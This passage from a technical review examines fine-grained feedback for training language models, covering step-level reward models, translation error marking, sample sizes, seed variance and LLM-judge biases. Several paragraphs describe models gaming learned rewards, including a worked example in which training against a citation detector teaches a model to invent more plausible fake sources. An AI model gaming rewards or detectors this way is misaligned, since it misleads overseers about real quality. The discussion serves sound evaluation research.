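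But these labels are based on outcomes, so a faulty step can score well if it still leads to the right answer. The step with "2 days in a day" would score well because continuations from it reach 12. These labels could help a model get more answers right while missing the faulty reasoning that Uesato and colleagues measured. Formal checking avoids this problem where it is available. *LeanPRM* uses Lean, a program that verifies proofs, to label steps, then trains a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

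A reward model trained on step labels can also assess solutions to new problems poorly. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that such models typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *BioPRM* (2026), which extends step checking to laboratory protocols, cites two benchmarks that show limitations of trained step verifiers.

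Training against such a reward model makes its mistakes more serious. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a language model can exploit systematic quirks in step scores without reasoning any better, and that naively using those scores as the main reward is problematic. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that checking final answers with software removes a learned judge that a model could game, but that a learned step reward brings one back. It therefore uses a program to check each step as well.

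Most kinds of writing have no such program. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step rewards still focuses mostly on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. Without such a program, methods for marking failures in prose have different weaknesses. Wu and colleagues trained reward models to find faults in new answers, but a language model could learn to exploit those reward models. Training directly on recorded marks, as in the translation study, involves no reward model to exploit, but the marks cover only text that somebody has already annotated.

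### What happens when the marks are wrong?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could mark translation errors in place of people. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro examples of human-annotated translations of a text and had it mark the errors in another translation of the same text. This worked better than fine-tuning a model for the task. People then marked the same translations, and their marks overlapped poorly with the model's, with a character-level F1 of 19.14 out of 100.

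F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Precision, the share of the characters Gemini marked that people had marked too, was 14.34%. Recall, the share of the characters people marked that Gemini also marked, was 28.76%:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 14.34 \times 28.76}{14.34 + 28.76} = 19.14$$

For every 100 characters that people marked, Gemini marked about 200, and only 29 of those were among the 100.

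By a rough estimate, a program that highlighted every character would have a slightly higher F1 than Gemini. In the English–German training data, on average 11% of the tokens in a translation belonged to marked errors. If a similar share of characters were wrong in the test translations, the program would have a precision of 11% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of about 20. The estimate is rough because the test translations came from a different system. Two people reached up to 51 on the same scale in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*.

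Zhang and colleagues didn't train a translation model on Gemini's marks, so we can't tell from the F1 how much harm the marks would do. Their method ignores everything after the first error, so one false mark near the beginning would remove most of a good translation from training.

Other studies did train on poor labels. Uesato and colleagues tried step labels from a rule that compared intermediate numbers. With the resulting reward model, 15.9% of answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% for human step labels and 14.8% for final-answer labels. The difference is small, but the rule-generated step labels were no better than final-answer labels. In the Text2Grad study, labelling most of the tokens in a summary gave worse results than a single score.

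### Can a model learn to mark errors without human marks?

A newer study found that it can, at least in translation. Lyu, Song and Qu (2026), in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, trained two versions of Qwen3-30B to detect translation errors. One learned from errors that people had marked in past competitions, and the other from errors that the model itself had marked in the same translations.

To make those marks, the model annotated each translation 256 times. The researchers scored every candidate annotation by its average similarity to the others:

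$$\text{score}(E) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{E' \in \mathcal{S}} u(E, E')$$

$E$ is a candidate, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all candidates, and $u$ is SoftF1, a version of F1 that works better for translations where one annotation is empty. The candidate with the highest score became the training label. If most of the 256 candidates mark "bench" as an error and a few mark other words, the label will be close to just marking "bench". Marks that occur only once or twice have little influence. The researchers then repeated the process with the newly trained model.

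The table compares the detectors with human marks on translations from the 2024 competition, on a scale from 0 to 1. KTO is a loss that treats each annotation as good or bad without pairing annotations.

| Training marks | Loss | Ranking translation systems | Comparing single translations | SoftF1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 | 0.396 |
| Human | Supervised | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 | 0.454 |
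| Human | KTO | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.910 | 0.469 |
| Model's own, two rounds | Supervised | 0.862 | 0.564 | 0.939 | 0.560 |
| Model's own, two rounds | KTO | 0.864 | 0.573 | 0.933 | 0.535 |

Training on the model's own marks gave better overlap with human marks than training on human marks did, even though people had also annotated the test data. A possible reason is that individual annotators are inconsistent, while a consensus of 256 attempts averages out much of the noise. For comparing single translations, the two kinds of training were about equally good.

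Lyu and colleagues' comparison favours their method because they selected their labels with SoftF1 and then used it as a test measure. F1 is closely related to SoftF1, so it offers little independent support. The ranking of translation systems is a more independent check, but there the best version gained only 0.013 over the untrained model. They also tested only one base model, on three language pairs.

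The detector trained by KTO on its own marks flagged 35,600 errors in the test set, while human annotators flagged 24,500. SoftF1 doesn't explicitly penalise excessive marks. The detector trained by supervised learning on human marks flagged too few errors, only 17,200. Over-marking could be the worse fault when the marks are used to repair a model, because each false mark would lower the probability of text that was fine.

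A consensus also can't include an error that is missing from every candidate. Results stopped improving or got worse after a third round of training, which Lyu and colleagues link to the candidates becoming too similar. Training all the models also took almost ten weeks on 48 H200 GPUs, with about 70% of that time spent generating candidates.

The study shows that human annotation may not be necessary to train an error detector for a task the base model can already do. It doesn't show that the detected errors would be good training data for a translation system, and it still measured success against human marks. The untrained model's F1 of 0.396 can't be compared directly with Gemini's 19.14, because the translations and annotations were different.

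A small set of human annotations can also be enough to train a model to annotate automatically. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts mark about 1,800 errors in the human and GPT-4 answers to 698 questions. They used these annotations to train a model that finds passages with missing information and explains what is missing. When another model used this feedback to rewrite answers, people preferred the new version to the baseline answer 84% of the time. As with other rewriting experiments, the improvement may come as much from the rewriting as from the annotations. Missing information is also hard to highlight, because the answer contains no text to mark.

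### Conditions for finer labels to help

The results so far, including those from earlier experiments, suggest four conditions.

| Condition | Finer labels helped | Finer labels added little or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| They cover what determines the result | Artificial image ratings that depended on the labelled attributes | Human image ratings, where the deciding attributes were unknown |
| They add to what cheaper labels show | Translation, where one total can stand for very different errors | School mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer |
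| They are accurate | Passages that GPT-4o marked after writing a critique | Step labels from a rule that compared numbers |
| The loss suits them | Targeted Negative Training on marked tokens | Negative likelihood on the same tokens |

These conditions mostly concern whether finer annotation improves answers, not whether it changes behaviour more specifically. Step labels that don't improve accuracy could still leave more of a model's other behaviour unchanged, but none of the experiments in mathematics or image rating measured that.

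Developers could test the second condition before paying for many annotations. They would train a reward model on whole-answer labels, have people mark where the faults begin in a few hundred answers, and check whether the model's score drops at those points. Uesato and colleagues made a similar comparison between their reward model and human step labels. If the score usually drops, more marks will mostly repeat what the model has already learned. If it rises at an invented citation, the whole-answer labels have trained the model to reward a fault, and marks are much more likely to be worth the cost.

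## How many examples, judgements and training runs are needed?

A few hundred annotated answers can be enough to train a better model, but it takes much more testing to show that the annotation made the difference. Reliably detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 780 independent judgements, and a test of specificity can take several thousand. Researchers also need to train each model several times, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can give quite different results.

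Reports on preference training tend to merge four sample sizes, each of which limits a different claim.

| What is counted | The claim it limits | CH-Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated outputs | How well a kind of label works with this much data | 277 |
| Test prompts | Whether the result holds on other prompts | 40 with human judges, 138 with a machine judge |
| Judgements | How precisely the win rate on those prompts is known | 263 human, 2,898 machine |
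| Independent training runs | Whether the method is better, or only the one model it happened to produce | No repeated runs reported |

A large number in one row can't make up for a small number in another. For example, no number of judgements can show whether a second training run would have given the same result.

### How many judgements does a win rate need?

If two models are equally good, each should win about half the comparisons. A test at 5% significance wrongly reports a difference between equal models 5% of the time. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To detect a true win rate $p$ with that power, the number of independent judgements is roughly

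$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The formula gives about 780 judgements to detect a win rate of 55%, 195 for 60% and 47 for 70%. Halving the win rate's distance from 50% takes about four times as many judgements.

Overall preference is therefore a very inefficient way to detect a specific correction. In the earlier example, training removed invented sources from one answer in twenty, and the new model won 52.5% of comparisons. Detecting that preference takes about 3,100 judgements if judges must always pick a winner, while detecting the correction by counting invented sources takes about 160 answers from each model.

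CH-Wang and colleagues used 263 human judgements to compare seven models, which comes to 12 or 13 for each of the 21 pairs. A pair's judgements alone would show a significant difference only if one model won at least 10 of 12 or 11 of 13. Even if the better model's true win rate were 70%, that would happen only 20% to 25% of the time.

They fitted Elo scores to all the judgements together, so the comparison between the stepwise and A/B models also draws on indirect evidence, such as how each did against the first-edits model. With $k$ models of similar strength and $n$ judgements per pair, the joint fit is as precise as $nk/2$ direct judgements. Here that is about 44, just under the 47 needed to detect a 70% win rate. Nine wins in 12 direct comparisons would give a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 91%, whereas the joint fit put the stepwise model's win rate between 51% and 81%.

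The extra precision depends on the assumption that one quality score per model explains every result. If judges liked the stepwise model's style only when comparing it with particular rivals, the indirect evidence would be misleading.

The machine judge compared every pair of models once on each of 138 prompts, for a total of 2,898 judgements. Its interval for the same lead ran from 207 to 291 Elo points, about a third as wide as the interval from human judgements. The stepwise model led the one trained on full rewrites by only 12 points, and 2,898 judgements were not enough to distinguish the two.

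### When judgements share a prompt

The power formula assumes that judgements are independent, but judgements on the same prompt are usually correlated. If a model writes one poor answer, it can lose several comparisons on that prompt. Some prompts may also suit one model better, so having more people judge them mostly repeats what the first judgement showed.

Survey statisticians describe this loss of information with the design effect:

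$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose five people compare two models on each of 40 prompts, so the number of judgements per prompt, $m$, is 5. Suppose also that the correlation between two judgements on the same prompt, $\rho$, is 0.3. The design effect is $1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, so the 200 judgements are worth about 91 independent ones. The researcher could reliably detect a win rate of about 65%, but not one of 60%. Even with more judges, the 40 prompts could not be worth more than about 133 independent judgements.

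Prompts can also resemble one another, which makes scores less precise. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score over repeated draws was 2.65 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.24 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the ten-template case, the usual 95% interval, which treats all problems as independent, contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, much as CH-Wang and colleagues resampled whole prompts, raised this to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate the variation between templates well.

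The correlation between related problems was 0.74 in that test but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software repository, so researchers should estimate $\rho$ in a pilot rather than copy it from another benchmark. In Qiu's tests, widening the intervals with a pilot estimate restored their coverage to 93–98% for scores based on single attempts. This matters for tests of specificity because a language model often writes the near-scope prompts from a short list of categories, as GPT-4 did for Stephan and colleagues.

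*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters. On a reading test, Miller found that these were three times as large as the simple ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual normal approximation makes intervals too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, even after correcting for clusters. In the paper's simulations with 100 independent questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true score 92.5% of the time.

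The approximation is worst for rare side effects. If a trained model refuses none of 40 harmless requests, the usual formula gives an interval of exactly 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 9%. A model that refuses 2% of harmless requests would refuse none of the 40 about 45% of the time.

### Why specificity needs more data

Suppose training on spans and training on A/B pairs both reduce invented sources by 40 points. The span model also leaves out genuine sources 10 points more often than the starting model, and the A/B model 20 points more often. The difference in specificity is $(40 - 10) - (40 - 20) = 10$ points. The starting model's rates cancel because both models began from it, but the four rates measured after training remain, and each has its own sampling error. Choosing models with an equal target effect doesn't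 remove the sampling error in the two 40-point reductions, because they are also estimates.

With $n$ answers per condition and a variance of $s^2$ per answer, an ordinary comparison of two rates has a variance of $2s^2/n$. The comparison of four rates has $4s^2/n$. To detect an effect of the same size, each condition needs twice as much data, and there are twice as many conditions, so the total is four times as large. An effect half the size needs four times as much again. For rates near 50%, the numbers are:

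| What the test has to detect | Answers per condition | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-point difference between two rates | 392 | 785 |
| A 10-point difference between two differences | 785 | 3,140 |
| A 5-point difference between two differences | 3,140 | 12,560 |

The last row is often the realistic one, because side effects tend to be smaller than the intended change. Rare faults take many answers to measure, even in a simple comparison. Showing that one model invents sources in 2.5% of its answers and another in 5% takes about 900 answers from each.

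Asking both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. If the models' scores on individual questions have a correlation of $r$, analysing the difference on each question multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by $1 - r$. Miller calls this a free improvement but appears to understate its size. In a worked example with a correlation of 0.5, the paper reports that the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but its own formula gives a fall of half, to 1/12. The mistake carries over to the paper's sample-size example, which gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference, when about 730 would be enough.

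Sampling several answers to each question also helps detect smaller differences. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference by more than 40%. Extra answers reduce the noise from sampling answers, but only more questions can reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

### How much does the random seed matter?

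In fine-tuning, the random seed usually determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same questions. The researchers had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes that turned out to be smaller than this 7.7-point gap. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and preference training may behave differently from the supervised fine-tuning used here.

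Studies of preference training differ widely in how much results vary between runs. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO five times and found a standard deviation of 2.27 points on school mathematics. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), three runs of each method gave standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points, while the improvement over DPO was about 4 points. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that results were generally less sensitive to the random seed after DPO than before.

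Side effects can vary much more than that. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, used online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers for a judge to compare. They measured how training a model to be less harmful changed its accuracy on seven general benchmarks. For Gemma-2B, with randomly chosen pairs and a safety reward model as the judge, accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90. They attribute the spread to occasional runs in which the model's general ability collapsed. With pairs selected by an active-learning rule, accuracy rose by an average of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. A researcher who ran each condition only once could have found a severe side effect or none.

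An average describes such results poorly, so researchers should report every run. They also need enough runs to see a collapse. If each run has a one in five chance of collapsing, five runs will include no collapses about a third of the time.

Variation between runs can also differ from one behaviour to another in the same model. All three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs almost always reasoned in Greek, but their accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points. Training on annotations could likewise correct the targeted behaviour in every run but have side effects that depend on the seed. Pooled scores can hide this variation. In *CaveBench* (2026), two runs of one preference method scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on questions about sequences of four events.

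If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the difference to detect, each method needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With Li's 2.27 points, detecting a 4-point difference takes about five runs per method, and a 2-point difference about 20. The true numbers are slightly higher, because researchers have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs. More test prompts don't help here. With one run per method and a $\sigma$ of 2 points, two identical methods would differ by more than 5.5 points about once in 20 experiments, even with unlimited prompts.

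Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number needed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared each of five DPO runs with the supervised model from the same seed. The gains averaged 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. A comparison of fine-grained annotation with standard preference training could pair its runs by starting both kinds of training from the same supervised checkpoint for each seed.

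Error bars can be useful but still omit variation between training runs, even when they are described as covering several seeds. The five seeds in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) only vary how finished models sample their answers. The standard errors in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) come from the AlpacaEval test. CH-Wang and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling prompts while keeping the trained models fixed.

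A software fault can hide all the variation between seeds. Li found that part of the training code never received the seed, so runs meant to differ were identical. After the fix, the standard deviation for DPO on a three-billion-parameter model was 2.01 points across two runs. Identical results across seeds are therefore a reason to check the code.

A single training run can support some claims. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, accepts one run for measurements such as processing speed, where many repetitions within the run show how much the result varies. It does not accept one run for a 2-point gain in accuracy or for a claim that a method is stable.

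### Testing many side effects at once

A thorough test of specificity measures many behaviours, which makes false alarms likely. The list of complaints in the highlighting study has 19 entries, so a model trained to correct one of them could be tested for changes in the other 18. If none of those 18 had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 60%.

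The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 18 tests lower it from 0.05 to 0.0028. Keeping 80% power at that threshold takes about 87% more data. Holm's method is less strict but limits false alarms just as well. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next with 0.05/17 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects it flags, which suits a first search for side effects. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, applies either Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg to every comparison, so that a researcher can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

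Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect. With five runs per method and the spread Li measured for DPO, a single comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gain. With the threshold corrected for 19 comparisons, the chance falls to about 40%. That no variant significantly beat DPO is therefore only weak evidence against gains of that size.

This matters even more when a researcher wants to show that annotation has few side effects, because testing too few prompts can hide real ones, and a strict correction for multiple comparisons makes them even easier to miss. A better method is to decide in advance how large a change would be acceptable, such as 3 points, and claim that a behaviour is unchanged only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit.

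### Does annotation need less data, or less work?

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known claim that fine-grained feedback saves data. The study used Muffin, a model that answers questions about images and often describes things that aren't there. Annotators rewrote the false segments in about 1,400 of its answers, and each original formed a training pair with its corrected version. An answer had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments on average.

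Yu and colleagues also changed DPO to give the corrected segments more weight. They replaced the log-probability of each answer with

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log p_t\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and $|y_u|$ and $|y_c|$ are the numbers of unchanged and corrected tokens. They set $\gamma$ to 5. In an answer of 60 tokens with 10 corrected, those 10 then carry half the total weight.

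People checked 146 answers from each model for hallucinations:

| Model | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| Muffin tuned only on ordinary image questions | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| Trained on corrections with plain DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained on corrections with the weighted loss | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination reported in the abstract covers only objects. Across all types, the reduction was 26%. The model tuned only on ordinary image questions showed half that reduction, so the corrections can't explain all of it, though they do seem responsible for the drop in hallucinated objects. The extra weight on corrected segments changed the overall result by three answers out of 146, too few to show that the weighting helped.

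Yu and colleagues trained a model on 2,200 human rankings of whole answers instead of their corrections. Training on 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate, which suggests that one correction was about as effective as 11 rankings. But the rates were based on 146 answers per model, so the true rates could differ by about 11 percentage points, though comparing the models answer by answer might narrow that range. The rankings also came from another project, so the two datasets differed in more than the type of label.

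The number of pairs doesn't account for how long each one takes to produce. Corrections saved work in this experiment only if correcting an answer takes less than 11 times as long as ranking a pair. In the highlighting study, the speed advantage also depends on what is counted. Highlighting produced training pairs more than nine times as fast as plain choices did, but pairs from the same chain of edits share most of their text, and the stepwise model did almost as well with about a fifth of them.

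A fair comparison would plot how much of the fault remains against hours of human work for each kind of label, to show how many hours each kind needs to reach the same result. At each point on the curve, researchers should train separately on several different subsets of the annotations, because a single set of 200 corrections may happen to be unusually useful.

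## How can the evaluator bias the result?

A model trained on annotated passages can score higher even if the marked faults are as common as before. Its answers may be longer or tidier, which many judges reward, or the model that helped to produce the training data may also grade the results. These biases matter most when the real difference is small. In the earlier example, training removed invented sources from one answer in twenty, and the new model won 52.5% of comparisons. Suppose training also reworded the other 19 answers without improving them. If the judge prefers the new wording in 55% of those comparisons, the new model wins about 57% overall, and about two thirds of its lead over 50% comes from the judge's preference for the wording.

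### What LLM judges reward besides quality

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the answer with a given feature, minus the share in which it chose the other answer. A judge that never calls a tie and picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs scores 0.4.

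| Feature | Bias scores of the five judges |
|---|---|
| Markdown formatting (headings, bold type, lists) instead of plain prose | 0.10 to 0.76 |
| Greater length, from padding without new facts | −0.12 to 0.44 |
| First position, with two identical answers | At most 0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Easier reading therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the models' preference for formatting, though two people is a very small sample. Each length score comes from 50 pairs, so the score of −0.12 could be due to chance. All five model judges are older than today's leading models, so researchers should test the judge they plan to use.

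Position had a larger effect than in Soumik's test in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test in which judges saw each pair in both orders. On overall quality, they chose the first position both times in 16.4% of pairs and the second both times in 5.4%. Soumik may have found a smaller effect because the two responses in each pair were identical, which makes a tie an easy verdict.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. In Soumik's tests, this lowered agreement with the correct answer by 1.5 to 11.1 points on pairs with one clearly better answer, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. The loss matters less for a win rate, where a tie counts as half a win for each model and the effects of position largely cancel.

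The judges in *PRIMEAPE* picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time when people called a tie and the judges did not. If 30% of comparisons were of this kind and one of two equally good models always wrote more, that model would win by about 56 to 44. People also tend to prefer longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests speech models, reports a length bias of 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for LLM judges. Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

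A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a bias towards concrete details, such as numbers and technical terms. An invented trial with a year and a sample size makes an answer look more concrete, so a judge that doesn't check sources may rate that answer above one without the invented trial.

### Why rewrites are especially exposed

Rewrites tend to differ from their originals in the same direction, whereas the better of two independent answers isn't always longer or tidier. In the highlighting study, CH-Wang and colleagues told Llama to check for and fix formatting errors at every step, whatever the annotator had marked. Training on these pairs of originals and rewrites can therefore teach a model to format its answers better as well as to avoid the marked faults.

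The human and machine scores in that study differ in a way that fits this concern. The table shows how many Elo points each model led the A/B model by:

| Training pairs | Lead with human judges | Lead with a GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| First edits | 60 | 59 |
| Full rewrites | 147 | 241 |
| Stepwise edits | 169 | 253 |
| Stepwise edits, cut to equal numbers | 155 | 226 |

The human judges and the GPT-4 judge agreed about the model trained on a single repair per answer, but GPT-4 gave much larger leads than the humans did to the models whose training pairs came from longer chains of rewriting. The human scores are too uncertain to rule out chance as the reason for this gap. Better formatting could also explain it, as could length, but CH-Wang and colleagues report no length-corrected scores, which would have helped to test the effect of length.

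Models may also favour features that don't improve an answer for users. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, asked models to write answers for different levels of user engagement and compared them with real answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. For higher engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. On the real platforms, explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. If a rewriter and an LLM judge both favour explicit reasoning, rewriting could raise the judge's score more than it improves the answer for users. However, the study measured how models write, not how they judge, and votes are a poor measure of correctness.

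### When training and scoring share a source

LLM judges tend to favour their own text. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answer may really be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by comparing judges with one another. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small ones.

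The leakage score measures how far a small model's win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates from two teachers. For copies of Mistral-7B taught by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the average win rate were 50%, this would mean 61.8% from the model's own teacher and 38.2% from the other. The effect was not universal, since the score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. The researchers also varied how the judge was related to the source of the training data:

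| Source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Answers written by the judge itself | 23.6% |
| Answers written by a model that had learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Answers written by a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| Answers written by a more distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |
| The judge's choices between two of the small model's answers | 5.2% |

The last row matters for comparisons between rewrites and A/B choices. A model that chooses between existing answers passes on less of its own style than one that writes new text. A judge related to the rewriter may therefore favour the model trained on rewrites. But the choices were used for DPO and the written answers for supervised training, so the different losses could explain part of the difference in how much style was passed on.

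Hiding the source of an answer doesn't stop a judge from favouring its own students, the models trained on its outputs. When Li and colleagues asked judges to recognise their own students' answers, the judges did little better than guessing, but a small classifier identified the student 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that naming an answer's author can also bias verdicts in either direction.

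Several of the experiments on annotation have some overlap between training and scoring:

| Experiment | What shaped the training | What produced the score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rewards by Wu and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective |
| Translation with marked errors | Error annotations | MetricX, tuned on the same collection of annotations |
| C3PO by Stephan and colleagues | Prompts written by GPT-4 | GPT-4, for 86 of 100 pieces of feedback |
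| Error detection by Lyu and colleagues | Labels selected with SoftF1 | SoftF1, among other measures |
| Self-rewriting by Dong and colleagues | Example answers from GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge |

Using the same detector to annotate training data and evaluate the model is harmful when the detector misses some failures. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain an invented source, and the detector finds the 15 with implausible titles. Training the model to avoid what the detector flags teaches it to invent more plausible titles. The detector now flags only three answers, but a person who looks up every source finds 16. The measured reduction is 80%, while the real reduction is 20%. A model trained on people's A/B choices would have had less opportunity to exploit the detector, so it would look worse by comparison.

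*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) measured the same problem in translation. A model wrote 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, and COMET selected one. The selected translations had a higher average COMET score than the model's ordinary translations (88.4 versus 87.2) but a lower BLEU score (40.2 versus 44.5). BLEU is a crude measure of word overlap, but COMET also overrated the selected translations relative to human scores.

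Switching to another metric did not fully solve the problem. MetricX scores also improved when COMET was used for selection, probably because the two metrics are trained on similar data. So the COMET scores in the marked-error study are only a partial check on its MetricX scores.

The distortion was milder when a metric was used only to select training data, which is closer to what happened in that study. By most metrics, the selected data were better than random data, but each metric tended to give higher scores to the model trained on the data it had been used to select. This kind of overlap between selection and evaluation is more likely to change the order of two good methods than to show a large improvement where there is none.

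### Human raters and chosen examples

A rater who knows which answer came from the annotated model may favour it in close cases. If 40% of comparisons are too close to call, and the rater gives 60% of those to the annotated model, two equal models will score 54 to 46. Even an honest rater can do this by acting on a vague sense that one answer "reads better".

Annotators can also be biased when they judge whether training fixed the problems they marked. They know what to look for, and may be pleased to find it fixed and pay less attention to everything else. They may also have unusual tastes. In the highlighting study, annotators rarely marked the same passages, so training on their marks could suit them better than other users. CH-Wang and colleagues had four people annotate the training answers and four judge the results, but don't say whether anyone did both or whether the judges knew which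 model had written each answer.

The original annotators are still the best judges of whether a complaint has been resolved, but new raters who haven't seen the complaint should decide whether the answer is better overall.

Developers can also mislead readers by choosing which examples to show. If a method makes a perfectly local repair in 1% of cases, a developer with 1,000 outputs has about ten such repairs to choose from. The programming example in the Text2Grad study has this weakness. Drawing examples at random, with failures included, would avoid this problem.

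### Choosing what to report

Researchers often save several checkpoints of a model during training and report the best one. If 18 equally good checkpoints have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about 1.8 points too high on average. The bias is smaller in practice because checkpoints tested on the same questions tend to make similar errors. It also partly cancels if both methods get the same number of attempts. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues chose the best of 18 checkpoints using the same questions on which they reported results, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues chose their loss functions using separate validation data.

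Trying several judge set-ups also raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good models using ten independent set-ups, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant win for the annotated model. The chance that at least one does is about 22%. Set-ups that judge the same answers aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 2.5%.

Research on judge bias can also overstate agreement by reporting the best of many results. The highest agreement with human preferences that Soumik reports, 71.0%, is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of at least 25 combinations of judge and method on the same 400 comparisons. Soumik did correct the significance tests for multiple testing across 20 comparisons.

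### Why specificity is easier to misjudge

An evaluator's instructions determine which changes it is likely to notice. If researchers ask a judge only whether an answer contains an invented source, its verdict won't show that the answers have also become shorter or that genuine sources have disappeared. If they ask which answer is better, the judge may miss a plausible invented source and choose based on tone.

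A judge asked for a general preference can also count side effects as improvements, as with the model that stopped inventing sources but also began giving longer, warmer answers. A judge that favours longer answers will prefer this model because its training changed more than the intended behaviour. On a test of overall quality, this bias inflates a gain that may be real. A reader who uses the score to compare how specifically each method fixed the failure would rank the methods in the wrong order.

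Comparing each model with its starting point removes evaluator errors that stay the same, such as always missing one invented source in five. Errors that depend on style remain, because training has changed the style.

Researchers should measure the target and the expected side effects with separate questions. They can also ask evaluators to list every difference between two answers without telling them which fault the training targeted. Some differences will be random, so the evaluators should compare pairs of answers from the untrained model in the same way. Only differences that appear more often after training would count as off-target effects.

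### Checks that reduce bias

For some faults, a program can do most of the judging. It can look up a cited title in a database, or count words, headings and refusals. But finding the title doesn't show that the paper supports the claim, and a genuine source may be missing from the database, so people still have to check a sample.

Where raters are necessary, they should work independently and not know which model wrote which answer. Removing the models' names may not be enough, because raters can recognise a model by its style. In the engagement study by Zhang and colleagues, raters compared real answers with matched AI answers that had been revised to explain less. They preferred the AI answers in 67.4% of judgements, although they more often thought the real ones were human-written. To check the blinding, the evaluator can ask raters at the end to guess which model was trained on the fine-grained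 annotations. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

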